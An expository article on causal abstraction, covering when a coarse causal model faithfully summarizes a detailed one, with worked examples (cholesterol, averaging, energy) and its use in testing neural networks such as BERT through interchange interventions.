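# Causal abstraction: when a high-level causal model faithfully summarizes a low-level one

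## When do two causal models describe the same system?

Causal abstraction is a mathematical theory of when a simple causal model faithfully summarizes a detailed one. A causal model predicts what happens to a system when someone intervenes on it, and most systems can be modeled at several levels of detail. A liter of gas contains about 10²² particles, and a physicist could in principle model the motion of each one. People who heat a closed vessel reason about temperature and pressure instead, and statistical physics explains why this works. Many other summaries, such as the average activity of a brain region, have little theory of that kind behind them. *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein, Weichwald et al., 2017) gave the first general definition of what the two models must have in common, which is that their predictions about the effects of interventions agree.

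*Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (Lorenz and Tull, 2026) motivates the theory with problems in science and AI: relating data and hypotheses that are at different levels of detail, getting AI systems to find causal variables in raw data, and explaining what a trained neural network computes. The neural network is unusual because its detailed model is fully known, whereas a detailed model of the weather or the brain is at best an approximation.

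### Variables, contexts and interventions

A structural causal model, also called a structural equation model, is a set of variables with one equation for each. The equation gives the variable's value from other variables and from outside factors that the model does not explain. Rubenstein and colleagues use a room with two light bulbs and a window. B1 and B2 equal 1 when the respective bulb is lit, and Light equals 1 when the room is light:

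B1 = E1

B2 = E2

Light = 1 if B1, B2 or E3 equals 1, and otherwise 0

The outside factors are E1 and E2, which stand for whatever lights the bulbs, and E3, which stands for daylight. A context is one full setting of the outside factors, so this model has eight contexts. In the context E1 = 1, E2 = 0, E3 = 0, the first bulb is on at night and the room is light.

An intervention sets chosen variables to chosen values by replacing their equations, and leaves all other equations alone. Removing the first bulb replaces B1 = E1 with B1 = 0, and in the context just described the room goes dark. Replacing the equation for Light with Light = 0 would leave both bulbs as they were, because intervening on an effect does not change its causes.

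If each outside factor is an independent fair coin flip, as in the original example, every intervention yields a probability distribution over states of the room. The room is light with probability 7/8 when nobody intervenes, 3/4 when one bulb is removed and 1/2 when both are. In this sense, a causal model is a family of distributions, one for each intervention. Rubenstein and colleagues also attach to each model a list of allowed interventions, which is the source of much of the later difficulty. Here the list contains doing nothing, removing either bulb and removing both, assuming that the light switch is out of reach and the window has no curtains.

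### The cholesterol case

Researchers long thought that total blood cholesterol caused heart disease, and they tested this by assigning patients to diets that raised or lowered it. Some experiments found that a higher total led to more heart disease, while others found that it led to less. Total cholesterol is the sum of low-density (LDL) and high-density (HDL) cholesterol. On the standard account, LDL promotes heart disease and HDL protects against it.

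Spirtes and Scheines illustrate the problem with hypothetical numbers in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*. In their model, the probability of heart disease is 0.4 when LDL and HDL cholesterol are both low, 0.3 when both are high, 0.8 when only LDL is high, and 0.1 when only HDL is high. A diet that raises only LDL and a diet that raises only HDL both bring total cholesterol to the same medium level, but the first leaves the patient with a risk of 0.8 and the second with a risk of 0.1, compared with about 0.48 in the whole population. Setting total cholesterol to medium therefore has no single effect, and Spirtes and Scheines call such a manipulation ambiguous. A randomized trial would not expose the ambiguity, because it would produce one number for whatever diets the experimenters happened to use, and nothing in the data would show that another diet could reverse the result.

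Adding the two kinds together works when the risk depends only on their total. In a second version of the model, the risk is 0.1, 0.3 or 0.8 for a low, medium or high total, so the total has a definite effect on heart disease. This version satisfies what Xia and Bareinboim (2025), in *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations*, call the abstract invariance condition, and the first version does not. The condition lets two detailed values share one coarse value only if their downstream effects are the same. Xia and Bareinboim also propose a way to do without the condition. They treat a coarse setting as a random draw from the detailed settings it covers, so "set the total to medium" means choosing at random among the diets that produce a medium total. This gives a definite prediction for the mixture of diets, but that prediction may be badly wrong about either diet.

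The medicine behind the example has become less certain, because HDL may be a marker of risk and not a cause. According to *CANHEART*, carriers of a gene variant that raises HDL should have had 13 percent fewer heart attacks if HDL were protective, but they had no fewer. Drugs that raise HDL also failed in several large trials. The example still works, since a diet that raises LDL would affect heart attack risk differently from one that raises an inert HDL by the same amount.

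### Exact transformations

The 2017 definition relates two models through two functions. The state map, written τ, turns each state of the low-level (detailed) model into a state of the high-level (coarse) one; in the cholesterol case it adds LDL and HDL and keeps heart disease as it is. The intervention map, written ω, turns each allowed low-level intervention into an allowed high-level one. Let P(i) be the low-level distribution under intervention i, and Q(j) the high-level distribution under intervention j. The high-level model is an exact transformation of the low-level model if

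τ(P(i)) = Q(ω(i)) for every allowed low-level intervention i.

The left side is the distribution we get by intervening in the detailed model and then coarsening every resulting state with τ. The right side is the distribution we get by coarsening the intervention first and then carrying it out in the coarse model. The two distributions must be the same. Total cholesterol fails because both diets correspond to "set the total to medium". The coarse model gives a single probability of heart disease for that intervention, while the detailed model gives 0.8 for one diet and 0.1 for the other.

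One of the definition's two requirements is that the intervention map be surjective, which means that every allowed high-level intervention comes from at least one low-level intervention. This ensures that if the detailed interventions correspond to physical actions, the coarse ones do too. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald, 2025) shows that if an experimenter counts an action as "setting B" only when the rest of the system responds as the model's own definition of that intervention requires, no experiment can refute any model that fits the undisturbed data. Experimenters therefore need independent grounds for deciding which actions count as which interventions, and the mathematics of transformations does not provide them.

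The intervention map must also preserve order. One intervention extends another if it makes all the same settings and possibly more, as removing both bulbs extends removing the first. If one low-level intervention extends another, its high-level counterpart must extend the other's. Rubenstein and colleagues use a small model to show why matching distributions are not enough. Let X3 be the sum of X1, X2 and some noise, and let the coarse model keep only X3 and the sum X1 + X2. If X2 always equals −X1, the sum is zero without any intervention. An intervention map can then send "do nothing" to "set the sum to 0", and "set X2 to 0" to "do nothing", and every distribution will match even though the coarse model represents an untouched system as a manipulated one.

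Requiring "do nothing" to map to "do nothing" does not solve this problem. Suppose instead that X1 always equals 1 unless someone intervenes on it. Setting X2 to 0 makes the sum 1, and setting both X1 and X2 to 0 makes it 0. In the detailed model, an experimenter can set X2 to 0 and then also set X1 to 0. In the coarse model, these interventions become "set the sum to 1" and "set the sum to 0", which conflict. Order preservation rules out both cases. The definition does not require the converse, because that would force the intervention map to be one-to-one, and a summary could then never merge several detailed interventions into one.

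Exact transformations compose. If model B is an exact transformation of model A, and model C is an exact transformation of B, then C is an exact transformation of A. A modeler can therefore coarsen a system in stages and check each stage separately.

### Dropping, settling, averaging

Rubenstein and colleagues prove that three common simplifications are exact under stated conditions. One is to delete variables. Modelers may delete a variable that influences nothing else in the model. In a model without causal loops, they may also delete a variable that no allowed intervention changes, provided they rewrite the remaining equations to include its influence.

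Another simplification replaces a process in time with its equilibrium. Suppose two quantities change in steps, and the next value of each is half the other's current value plus 1. Both settle at 2. The equilibrium model has the equations Y1 = ½·Y2 + 1 and Y2 = ½·Y1 + 1, which have the same solution. If someone holds the second quantity at 0 throughout, the first settles at 1, as the equilibrium model also predicts. The equilibrium equations form a loop even though the process in time has none, so a causal model with loops can be interpreted as describing the equilibrium of a process without them.

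The remaining simplification, aggregation, is the one that went wrong with cholesterol. Suppose two variables X1 and X2 drive two others, and ignore noise for the moment:

Y1 = X1 + 2·X2

Y2 = 2·X1 + X2

The coarse model keeps only the mean of the X variables and the mean of the Y variables. Setting (X1, X2) to (0, 4) gives Y1 = 8 and Y2 = 4, with a mean of 6. Setting them to (2, 2) gives 6 and 6, again with a mean of 6. In both cases the mean of X is 2, and in general mean Y = 3 × mean X. It works because X1 contributes 1 + 2 = 3 to the total of the Y variables for each unit, and X2 contributes 2 + 1 = 3, so it does not matter how a given mean is divided between them. With n causes and m effects, where each cause contributes the same total a, the slope is a·n/m. (Rubenstein and colleagues print a/m, which omits a factor; Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, have the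 correct value.)

If the second equation is instead Y2 = 2·X1 + 3·X2, setting (X1, X2) to (0, 4) gives Y values of 8 and 12, with a mean of 10, while (2, 2) gives 6 and 10, with a mean of 8. Both settings have a mean X of 2 but produce different means of Y, so no model of the means is exact.

When one summary of a system fails, another may still work. *Products, Abstractions and Inclusions of Causal Spaces* (Buchholz, Park and Schölkopf, 2024) gives a case with Y1 = 3·X1 + X2 and Y2 = X2. The sum of the causes, X1 + X2, does not determine the plain sum of the effects, 3·X1 + 2·X2, but it does determine the weighted sum Y1 + 2·Y2, which equals 3·(X1 + X2). In the example where averaging failed, the difference Y2 − Y1 equals X1 + X2, so a coarse model built on that difference is exact, though the difference may not be a quantity anyone cares about.

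### Three counterexamples and their repairs

Beckers and Halpern (2019) accept the idea behind exact transformations but argue that the definition is too permissive. They give examples of pairs of models that satisfy it even though nobody would call one a summary of the other.

The choice of probability distribution can make one model an exact transformation of another with different causal relations. Suppose a model has a switch and a lamp, with Switch = U and Lamp = Switch. In a second model, Switch = U and Lamp = 1, so the lamp is lit whether or not the switch is on. Let the state map leave every state unchanged, let "do nothing" be the only allowed intervention, and let U equal 1 with certainty. Both models are then always in the state with the switch on and the lamp lit, so the second is an exact transformation of the first. Beckers and Halpern show that any two models can be related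 in a similar way, by fixing each model in a single context, allowing only "do nothing", and mapping every state of one model to the one state that the other occupies.

They fix this with the uniform transformation, which requires that for every distribution over low-level contexts, some distribution over high-level contexts makes the transformation exact. The model in which the lamp always burns fails this requirement, because if U has any chance of being 0, the original lamp is sometimes dark, and that model has no context in which its lamp is dark.

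The definition then no longer depends on probabilities. If all the probability is on one low-level context, the outcome of every intervention is certain, so a single high-level context must reproduce all of those outcomes. Beckers and Halpern prove that a uniform transformation exists exactly when a context map can assign such a high-level context to every low-level one. *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) identifies this context map as the main constraint that the later definition adds. It also shows that, without the context map, a state map can rearrange values that have equal probability and remain exact, even if the rearrangement has no causal meaning.

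A badly chosen intervention map can cause a similar problem. In one model, X1 = U1 and X2 = X1, so X1 causes X2. In another, X1 = U1 and X2 = U2, so neither variable affects the other. Suppose the first model allows only interventions that set X1, and the second allows only those that set both variables to the same value. The state map again changes nothing, and the intervention map sends "set X1 to 0" to "set X1 and X2 to 0". After these interventions, both variables are 0 in both models in every context, and the same holds for 1. Each model is therefore a uniform transformation of the other, because the intervention map sets X2 directly to the value that the missing causal link would have given it.

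Beckers and Halpern respond by deriving this map from the state map instead of leaving it to be chosen freely. A low-level intervention restricts the detailed model to the states in which the chosen variables have their chosen values. The state map takes these states to a set of high-level states. If that set contains exactly the high-level states in which certain coarse variables have certain fixed values, then fixing those variables at those values is the corresponding high-level intervention. Otherwise, the low-level intervention has no counterpart. In the averaging example, setting (X1, X2) to (0, 4) corresponds to setting the mean of X to 2. In the cholesterol model, setting HDL alone to low has no counterpart, because it limits the total to low or medium without fixing it at either value.

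The state map between the models with and without the link is the identity, so the derived map is too, and "set X1 to 0" must correspond to itself. No single context of the unlinked model can then match the linked model, because U2 would have to be 0 for one setting of X1 and 1 for the other.

In the last counterexample, the high-level model contains more than the original. It is built by adding to any model a switch variable that influences every other variable. The old equations hold when the switch is 1, and arbitrary new equations hold when it is 0. The state map adds "switch = 1" to each original state, and the high-level distribution keeps the switch at 1. The enlarged model is a uniform transformation of the original, although half of its possible behavior corresponds to nothing in the system. Requiring the state map to be surjective, so that every high-level state is the image of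 some low-level state, excludes the enlarged model because no original state maps to "switch = 0".

Surjectivity is also needed to rule out the unrelated models. Beckers and Halpern write that uniformity excludes their general construction, but uniformity does not exclude the construction as they state it. If the state map sends every low-level state to the same high-level state, the coarse model can match any low-level distribution by staying in the single context that produces that high-level state. Surjectivity excludes such a map unless the coarse model has only one state.

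### The definition of τ-abstraction

Put together, the repairs give the relation that Beckers and Halpern call a τ-abstraction. The state map τ must be surjective. The allowed high-level interventions must be exactly those that the derived intervention map ω yields from the allowed low-level ones. And there must be a surjective context map σ such that

τ(Low(u, i)) = High(σ(u), ω(i)) for every low-level context u and every allowed low-level intervention i,

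where Low(u, i) is the state of the detailed model in context u under intervention i, and High is the same for the coarse model. The formula resembles the one for exact transformations, but it equates single states where the earlier one equated distributions, and it leaves the modeler no separate choice of intervention map.

The averaging example meets the definition. We add noise terms V1 and V2 to the two original Y equations, and the context map takes the mean of each group of outside factors. With X1 = 0, X2 = 4, V1 = 1 and V2 = 3, the detailed model gives Y1 = 9 and Y2 = 7, whose mean is 8. The coarse model multiplies the mean of X1 and X2, which is 2, by 3 and adds the mean noise of 2, which also gives 8.

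The list of allowed interventions still matters. Setting X1 alone leaves the mean of X free to take any value, because X2 can compensate, so the derived map sends this intervention to "do nothing". But changing X1 does alter the means, so the modeler has to leave this intervention off the list. Two stricter relations, strong and constructive abstraction, limit how far such restrictions may go. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern, 2019) relaxes the requirement of perfect agreement.

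Buchholz and colleagues keep probabilities in the definition. They work with causal spaces, a framework that does not start from equations. A causal space separately specifies the distribution of the undisturbed system and the distribution that results from setting any group of variables to any values. Their consistency condition compares the interventional distributions directly, whatever the undisturbed probabilities are, and covers every intervention on the groups of variables that the summary merges. They reply that the first objection therefore does not apply to their framework, because a convenient distribution cannot hide a disagreement between the models. They consider this masking an artifact of structural causal models, where a single distribution over outside factors determines how the system behaves both undisturbed and under intervention.

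The reply does not fix the 2017 definition for structural causal models, and Buchholz and colleagues do not say that it does. Their own framework also relies on surjectivity. If the state map is deterministic and surjective, at most one causal space on the coarse variables fits the detailed one. For transformations in general, their condition does not constrain the coarse model at states with probability zero.

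Researchers have not settled on one definition. Lorenz and Tull find no consensus on which of the related notions suits which situation. *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (2026) still starts from the exact transformation.

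## What if the match holds only for some interventions, or only roughly?

A τ-abstraction guarantees agreement only for the interventions on the modeler's list, and a short list makes the guarantee weak. If the list contains only "do nothing" and interventions that fix every variable, the models may still disagree when an intervention fixes only some of the variables. Beckers and Halpern therefore also define a stricter relation, strong abstraction, which doesn't let the modeler choose the interventions.

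### Strong abstraction

A strong abstraction allows every high-level intervention, and each must have at least one low-level counterpart. Whenever the derived intervention map assigns a high-level intervention to a low-level one, the two models must also agree on the effects of that pair in every context.

Beckers and Halpern show how a sensible summary can fail this test. An object above the ground has a velocity V, a height H and a mass M, none of which affects the others. The coarse model keeps only two quantities, kinetic energy and potential energy:

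K = ½·M·V²

P = 9.81·M·H

In the context where velocity, height and mass all equal 1, K is 0.5 and P is 9.81. Setting the mass to 2 doubles both energies in the detailed model, to 1 and 19.62. But with the mass fixed at 2, a suitable velocity and height can still produce any pair of energies, so the derived map sends the intervention to "do nothing". The coarse model has only one state per context when nobody intervenes, so it cannot match both the original and the doubled energies.

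Beckers and Halpern restore a τ-abstraction by forbidding interventions on mass alone. Their list of allowed interventions contains "do nothing" and setting all three variables together, which corresponds to setting both energies. This is a weak test of the coarse model, because the models automatically agree once every variable is fixed. A more informative list allows setting velocity, height, both or neither, always with the mass held at 1. Setting the velocity to v then corresponds to setting K to ½·v², and P stays the same in both models. The coarse model now supports every intervention on the energies, but it describes only objects of mass 1.

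A summary can also fail because its variables constrain each other. In another of their examples, the detailed model is a grid of 100 × 100 black or white pixels, and the coarse model counts the black pixels in the upper half and in the left half. The two halves share 2,500 pixels, so if all 5,000 pixels in the upper half are black, the left half has at least 2,500 black pixels. An experimenter can't fix one count and leave the other free to take any value, so the two can only be set together. Beckers and colleagues raise the same problem for the ideal gas law, where it is unclear what it would mean to change the temperature while holding pressure and volume constant.

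### Constructive abstraction

A constructive abstraction is a strong abstraction in which the value of each high-level variable depends only on its own group of low-level variables. The groups do not overlap, and some low-level variables may belong to none of them. Beckers and Halpern expect this to be the most common kind in practice.

In one example, a campaign can run either or both of two advertisements to influence how 99 people vote on a proposal. The coarse model keeps the advertisements, the number of yes votes in each of three groups of 33 voters, and whether the proposal wins. Fixing all 33 votes in a group, with 20 of them yes, corresponds to setting that group's count to 20. Fixing a single vote to yes has no counterpart in the coarse model, because it rules out a count of 0 but doesn't determine the count.

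*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) shows that three operations are enough to build any constructive abstraction: dropping variables, merging several variables into one, and merging values of a variable. In the vote, merging the 33 variables of a group yields one variable with 2³³ values, about 8.6 billion, one for each way the group can vote. Merging all values with the same number of yes votes leaves 34 values. This works because the outcome depends only on the total, but it would fail if one voter's vote counted twice.

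Definitions differ on what dropping a variable requires. Under the 2019 definition, a dropped variable must not affect anything the coarse model keeps, because the state map ignores it and setting it therefore corresponds to "do nothing". If X affects Y only through Z, a modeler cannot drop Z, since setting Z changes Y. Lorenz and Tull define constructive abstraction using only interventions on whole groups of variables. This excludes interventions on Z, so the modeler may drop it. Beckers and Halpern call all the simplifications in the 2017 paper constructive, but for dropping intermediate variables this is true only under Lorenz and Tull's looser definition.

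### Are strong abstractions always constructive?

Beckers and Halpern conjectured that every strong abstraction is constructive, perhaps under "a few minor technical conditions". They did not prove this or specify the conditions. The energy example makes the conjecture plausible because kinetic and potential energy both depend on mass, and intervening on mass breaks the strong abstraction.

A small example shows that some condition is necessary, though. The coarse model has two unconnected lamps, each lit or dark according to its own outside factor. The detailed model has a switch for each lamp and one shared controller. A switch can be on, off or on "auto", in which case the lamp copies the controller. Unless someone intervenes, each switch is on or off according to its lamp's outside factor. When someone moves one switch to auto, the controller takes the value of that lamp's outside factor,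 so the lamp stays as it was. Moving both switches to auto forces the lamps to match without fixing the state of either, so this intervention has no counterpart in the coarse model unless someone also sets the controller. The models agree on every intervention that has a counterpart, so the abstraction is strong. It is not constructive, because the state map uses the controller to determine the state of each lamp.

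*Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (Englberger and Dhami, 2025) presents two other examples as strong abstractions that are not constructive. Both are motivated by neural networks, where a concept may correspond to a direction in the space of activations and not to a single neuron. In the first, the coarse variables are the sum and the difference of two activations, X1 + X2 and X1 − X2. Setting X1 to 4 makes the sum 4 + X2 and the difference 4 − X2, so neither is fixed. Setting both activations fixes both coarse variables. No ordinary intervention sets the sum alone, so this abstraction is not strong in the 2019 sense. The second example has three concepts in two dimensions. If each concept is a linear function of the two activations, any two concepts determine the third, so the state map is not surjective. Neither example therefore refutes the conjecture.

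Lorenz and Tull change the definition instead. They allow low-level interventions to replace equations with new equations, not only with constants. Such an intervention can adjust both activations to make their sum 4 without changing their difference. They prove that, with these interventions, a class of abstractions that spread concepts across variables is strong. They also report that if low-level interventions can only set variables to values, a strong abstraction in their sense divides the low-level variables into separate groups. This result supports the intuition behind the conjecture, but they write that it does not yet settle the conjecture, because their definitions differ from the 2019 ones in other ways. The conjecture remains open and cannot be settled until someone states the conditions.

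### Measuring the error

Most scientific summaries fail even the weaker definitions, because their predictions are only roughly right. Beckers and colleagues give the example of wind patterns over the equatorial Pacific, which affect sea surface temperatures. Chalupka and colleagues had summarized each pattern by a variable with a few states, one of which corresponded to El Niño. Their coarse model was informative about the detailed one but did not match it exactly.

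An approximate abstraction allows the two routes to a high-level state, intervening before coarsening or after it, to end in different places, up to a stated distance. For a given context map σ, the error is the largest value of

distance( τ(Low(u, i)), High(σ(u), ω(i)) )

over all low-level contexts u and allowed interventions i. The distance between the models is this worst-case error under the best choice of σ. It is zero exactly when the coarse model is a τ-abstraction. The modeler chooses how to measure distance between high-level states, and a researcher who does not care about one variable can give it no weight. An error of 2 therefore means little without the scale behind it.

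The averaging example that failed earlier shows how this works. Its equations were Y1 = X1 + 2·X2 and Y2 = 2·X1 + 3·X2. Let X1 and X2 range from 0 to 4, leave out noise, and measure the error in the mean of Y. Consider the coarse rule

mean Y = 4 × mean X.

The true mean of Y is (3·X1 + 5·X2)/2, while the rule predicts (4·X1 + 4·X2)/2. The error is half the gap between X1 and X2, so it is at most 2.

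No other rule based on the mean of X does better. Setting (X1, X2) to (0, 4) gives a mean Y of 10, and setting them to (4, 0) gives 6. Both correspond to setting the mean of X to 2, so any single prediction is off by at least 2 for one of them. A different context map does not help either, because the two outcomes differ within the same context.

### How people actually intervene

The worst case may be one that nobody would bring about. Superheating one corner of a room and freezing the rest could produce an average of 70°F, but someone who sets the room to 70°F typically uses a heater with a fan, which spreads the warmth fairly evenly. Beckers and colleagues represent such knowledge with an intervention distribution, which assigns a probability to each low-level way of carrying out a given high-level intervention. The error for a high-level intervention is then an average over these low-level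 interventions and over contexts, and the distance between the models is the largest of these averages across all high-level interventions.

In the averaging example, suppose someone sets the mean of X to 2 and every pair with that mean is equally likely. The gap between X1 and X2 is then 2 on average, so the expected error is 1. If interventions nearly always set X1 and X2 to almost the same value, the expected error is close to 0. The equations are the same in both cases, so the summary's accuracy depends partly on which interventions people make.

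An average can hide rare failures. If 99 of 100 interventions set X1 and X2 to the same value and the other sets them to (0, 4), the expected error is 0.02, but one prediction in a hundred is off by 2. Beckers and colleagues therefore also define a measure of the probability that the error exceeds a chosen threshold.

### Splitting an approximate abstraction

Physicists often explain the ideal gas law in two steps. They pretend the particles collide without friction, which is an approximation, and then replace the particles' kinetic energies with a temperature, which is an abstraction. Beckers and colleagues ask whether every approximate abstraction splits in this way.

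If a coarse model is an exact abstraction, changing its equations so that its predictions move by at most α produces an approximate abstraction with an error of at most α. If the approximation comes before the abstraction, the error may grow or shrink, because a small distance between detailed states can become a large one between coarse states.

Splitting an approximate abstraction into a change to the detailed model and an exact abstraction of the changed model is harder. In the averaging example, changing the second equation to Y2 = 3·X1 + 2·X2 achieves this by making the rule "mean Y = 4 × mean X" exact. Changing the coarse model instead cannot work, since no coarse model gives both 10 and 6 for the same intervention. Beckers and colleagues prove that a split through a changed detailed model always exists when each coarse variable has its own group of detailed variables. Their theorem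 does not require the changed model to resemble the original, and the proof builds the changed model's equations from the coarse model, so the existence of a split is no evidence that the approximation is good.

Without separate groups, even this split can fail. Suppose A, B and C are always 0 unless someone sets them, and the coarse variables record whether A differs from B and whether B differs from C. In the coarse model, neither pair ever differs. Setting B to 1 makes both pairs differ, so the model is only approximate. To make it exact, we would have to change the detailed model so that A follows B when someone sets B, and B follows A when someone sets A. The equations would then form a loop, which Beckers and colleagues exclude.

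### Building the lost detail into the coarse model

An intervention distribution lets us average the error of a fixed coarse prediction. The projected abstractions of Xia and Bareinboim use the same kind of information to change the prediction itself. They split a detailed variable into a part that the coarse model keeps and a part that it drops. The dropped part becomes a source of randomness in the equations of the variables it affects. In the averaging example, when the mean of X is 2, such a model would predict a spread of outcomes between 6 and 10 instead of predicting 8.

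Xia and Bareinboim illustrate the idea with two insurance companies and three plans. Two of the plans are cheap, but the probability that the insurer approves a claim is 0.9 under one and 0.1 under the other. Half of the plans each company offers are cheap. The plan with the 0.9 approval rate makes up 80 percent of the cheap plans at the first company and 20 percent at the second. If the random draw follows these shares, a cheap plan leads to approval with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74 at the first company and 0.26 at the second. The two companies are equally common, so the overall probability is 0.5.

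This requires an extra causal link in the coarse model. In the detailed model, the company affects approval only through the plan. Once the coarse model merges the cheap plans, the company also affects approval directly, because it influences which cheap plan the customer has. According to Englberger and Dhami, the simpler chain still holds if the proportions within a merged value don't depend on its causes. If both companies sold the two cheap plans in the same proportions, knowing the company wouldn't help predict approval once the plan was known to be cheap.

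### A test of the measures

Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, tested whether such error measures can distinguish good summaries from bad ones. They built ten simulated systems, some with discrete and some with continuous states, some static and some changing over time. They paired each system with a high-level explanation that experts accept and a handmade state map. They then altered either the system or the explanation so that the two no longer matched, and checked which of more than thirty measures detected the mismatch.

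The measures fell into four families, which compare the two models' outputs alone, how their outputs respond to inputs, what information their internal states carry, and what happens under interventions. Only measures from the last family reliably separated valid from invalid explanations, and only when the interventions also included variables that the explanation leaves out. The 2019 definition of strong abstraction includes this check, but definitions based on whole groups omit it. Without the check, an explanation can pass even though a variable it leaves out affects the result.

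Méloux and colleagues also propose a measure called the causal abstraction error. To calculate it, they draw a high-level intervention at random, then a low-level counterpart and a context, and compute the distance between the two routes. They repeat this many times and combine the distances into one number. Some draws intervene on variables that the explanation omits, which should change nothing in the explanation. The measure passed every test on all ten systems, and in some cases 30 sampled interventions were enough for a stable value.

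A stable average is still weak evidence about rare errors. If one intervention in a hundred goes badly wrong, 30 random draws will miss the problem about 74 percent of the time. The benchmark also supplied the correct state maps, which researchers studying an unfamiliar system have to find. For neural networks, they have mostly relied on interchange-intervention accuracy, which compares only outputs. Méloux and colleagues point out that even a perfect score therefore does not rule out mismatches in the intermediate variables.

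## How is a neural network tested against an algorithm?

In a neural network, every activation (the number that a neuron outputs on a given input) is a variable, and the trained weights determine its equation. Nothing is random, so the input serves as the context. A researcher can record any activation and overwrite it with any other value. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) point out in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* that this removes the usual obstacle to causal inference, which is unobservable variables. The hard part is finding an algorithm that summarizes the network and working out which activations correspond to which of the algorithm's variables.

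### Swapping activations between runs

Suppose a network takes three digits a, b and c and outputs their sum. It might run this algorithm:

S = a + b

output = S + c

An alternative algorithm first computes T = b + c and then adds a. Both algorithms always give the right sum, so you can't tell from the network's ordinary outputs which one it runs.

An interchange intervention can test whether a particular place in the network stores S, the sum of the first two inputs. The researcher runs the network on a source input, say (4, 5, 7), and records the activations at that place. The researcher then runs the network on a base input, (1, 2, 3), replaces the activations at that place with the recorded ones, and lets the network compute the rest. The same operation on the algorithm takes S = 4 + 5 = 9 from the source and c = 3 from the base, so the output should be 12. If the place stores T = 5 +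 7 = 12 instead, the output should be 1 + 12 = 13. An output of 6 would mean the swap made no difference, and 16 would suggest that the whole answer passes through that place.

The inputs must be chosen so that the algorithm and its rival predict different outputs. The predictions differ unless a and c change by the same amount between base and source. Geiger, Lu and colleagues illustrate the method with the source (4, 5, 6), where a and c do change by the same amount, so both algorithms predict 12 and the example cannot distinguish them.

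The 1,000 possible inputs form a million pairs of base and source. If the network matches the first algorithm on all of them, every intervention on S has a counterpart in the network. If the same holds for the place that stores c, and for both places together, the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of the network.

A more common technique is to train a small classifier, called a probe, to read a value from the activations. A successful probe shows that the value is present, but not that the network uses it. Geiger, Lu and colleagues construct a network with three hidden neurons, which compute a + b, a + b + c, and c. The output copies only the second neuron. A probe can read a + b perfectly from the first neuron, yet swapping that neuron's activation never changes the output. In the example above, the output would stay at 6.

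### Interchange-intervention accuracy

Real networks seldom pass every such test, so researchers usually report interchange-intervention accuracy, the share of interventions on which the network's output matches the algorithm's prediction. They draw a base and one or more sources at random, make the swap in both models, and count the matches. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues show that this measure is a special case of approximate abstraction. In this case, the distance between two high-level states is 0 if their outputs agree and 1 if they do not, and the error is the average over random swaps rather than the worst case. An accuracy of 95 percent is therefore an average error of 0.05.

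The score means little without a baseline. A location that has no effect on the network's output still counts as a match whenever the swap would not have changed the algorithm's answer. In the addition task, this happens when a + b is the same for base and source, which is true of about 7 percent of random pairs. If the swapped variable is a yes-or-no value that always affects the answer, and both values are equally common, the answer stays the same half the time, so a score of 50 percent is no evidence that the location represents the variable.

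The test also leaves out many interventions. Once the researcher has chosen which activations belong to S, the state map assigns each pattern of those activations the value that S takes on the input that produced it. If two inputs produce the same pattern but give S different values, no such map exists and the abstraction fails. Patterns that no input produces have no assigned value, so no interchange intervention sets them. A perfect score for all variables therefore shows agreement only on interventions that the state map covers, and only on their effect on the output, although *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) describes it as agreement on "all possible interventions". The test also doesn't cover activations that belong to no variable of the algorithm.

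Researchers can try every swap on a very small network. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues built one by hand for a task called hierarchical equality. The input is two pairs of shapes, and the answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does. With three shapes there are 3⁴ = 81 inputs, so a base and two sources can be combined in 81³ = 531,441 ways. Their program confirmed that the network and the algorithm agree on every swap, including the intermediate variables. For larger networks, researchers have to test a sample of the swaps.

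### An early test on language

The 2021 paper was the first large application of the theory to neural networks. Its task, Multiply Quantified Natural Language Inference, is to decide whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it, or does neither. For example, "every baker eats no bread" contradicts "no angry baker eats no bread". The labels come from a tree-shaped algorithm that compares matching words, then the phrases that contain them, and finally the whole sentences.

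Geiger, Lu and colleagues trained two networks on 500,000 examples. BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, reached 88.5 percent accuracy on new examples. An older recurrent network reached 46.3 percent, although both had scored above 99 percent on the training data. Without extra training examples that labeled the parts of each sentence, BERT's accuracy on new examples fell to 54.5 percent.

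To find out whether BERT had learned something like the tree, they tested the tree's intermediate variables one at a time. One was the relation between the two sentences' object phrases, such as "book" and "odd book". At each candidate location in the network, they swapped activations between every ordered pair of 1,000 examples that the network had labeled correctly, making a million interventions per location. They reported the success rate at each location, counting only swaps that changed the answer, but their main measure was the largest set of examples within which every swap worked in both directions and at least one changed the answer.

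For almost every variable, BERT had a location where this set made up a sizable part of the 1,000 examples. The older network's sets were much smaller. The best location for the object phrases was in BERT's fourth layer, above the adjective in the first sentence, whereas probes found the same relation at almost every location tested.

This is evidence that BERT uses such variables on some inputs. But the researchers tested each variable in a separate experiment, so the results do not show that BERT runs the whole tree at once. They also chose the location and the set of examples after seeing which swaps worked, which biases the results toward the hypothesis.

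### When variables share neurons

In a network, constructive abstraction gives each variable of the algorithm its own neurons. Training does not require a network to be organized in this way, and many neurons respond to several unrelated concepts. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, show with a tiny network how this can hide a correct algorithm. The network takes two inputs p and q, each 0 or 1, and decides whether both are 1:

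H1 = 0.94·p − 0.34·q

H2 = 0.34·p + 0.94·q

output = "true" if H1 + H2 − 1.8 is above 0

The hidden neurons H1 and H2 hold p and q rotated by 20 degrees, so each neuron depends on both inputs. The algorithm being tested stores p and q separately and then combines them. With (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, replacing the base's p with the source's makes both values 1, so the algorithm predicts "true". If H1 stands for p, the network combines H1 = 0.60 from the source with H2 = 0.94 from the base. Their sum minus 1.8 is −0.26, so the network outputs "false". The test also fails on this pair if H2 stands for p.

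If we first rotate the two activations back by 20 degrees, the new coordinates are exactly p and q. Swapping the first coordinate gives (1, 1), and rotating forward again gives H1 = 0.60 and H2 = 1.28. The total is now 0.08, and the network outputs "true", as predicted. The choice of coordinates caused the earlier failure.

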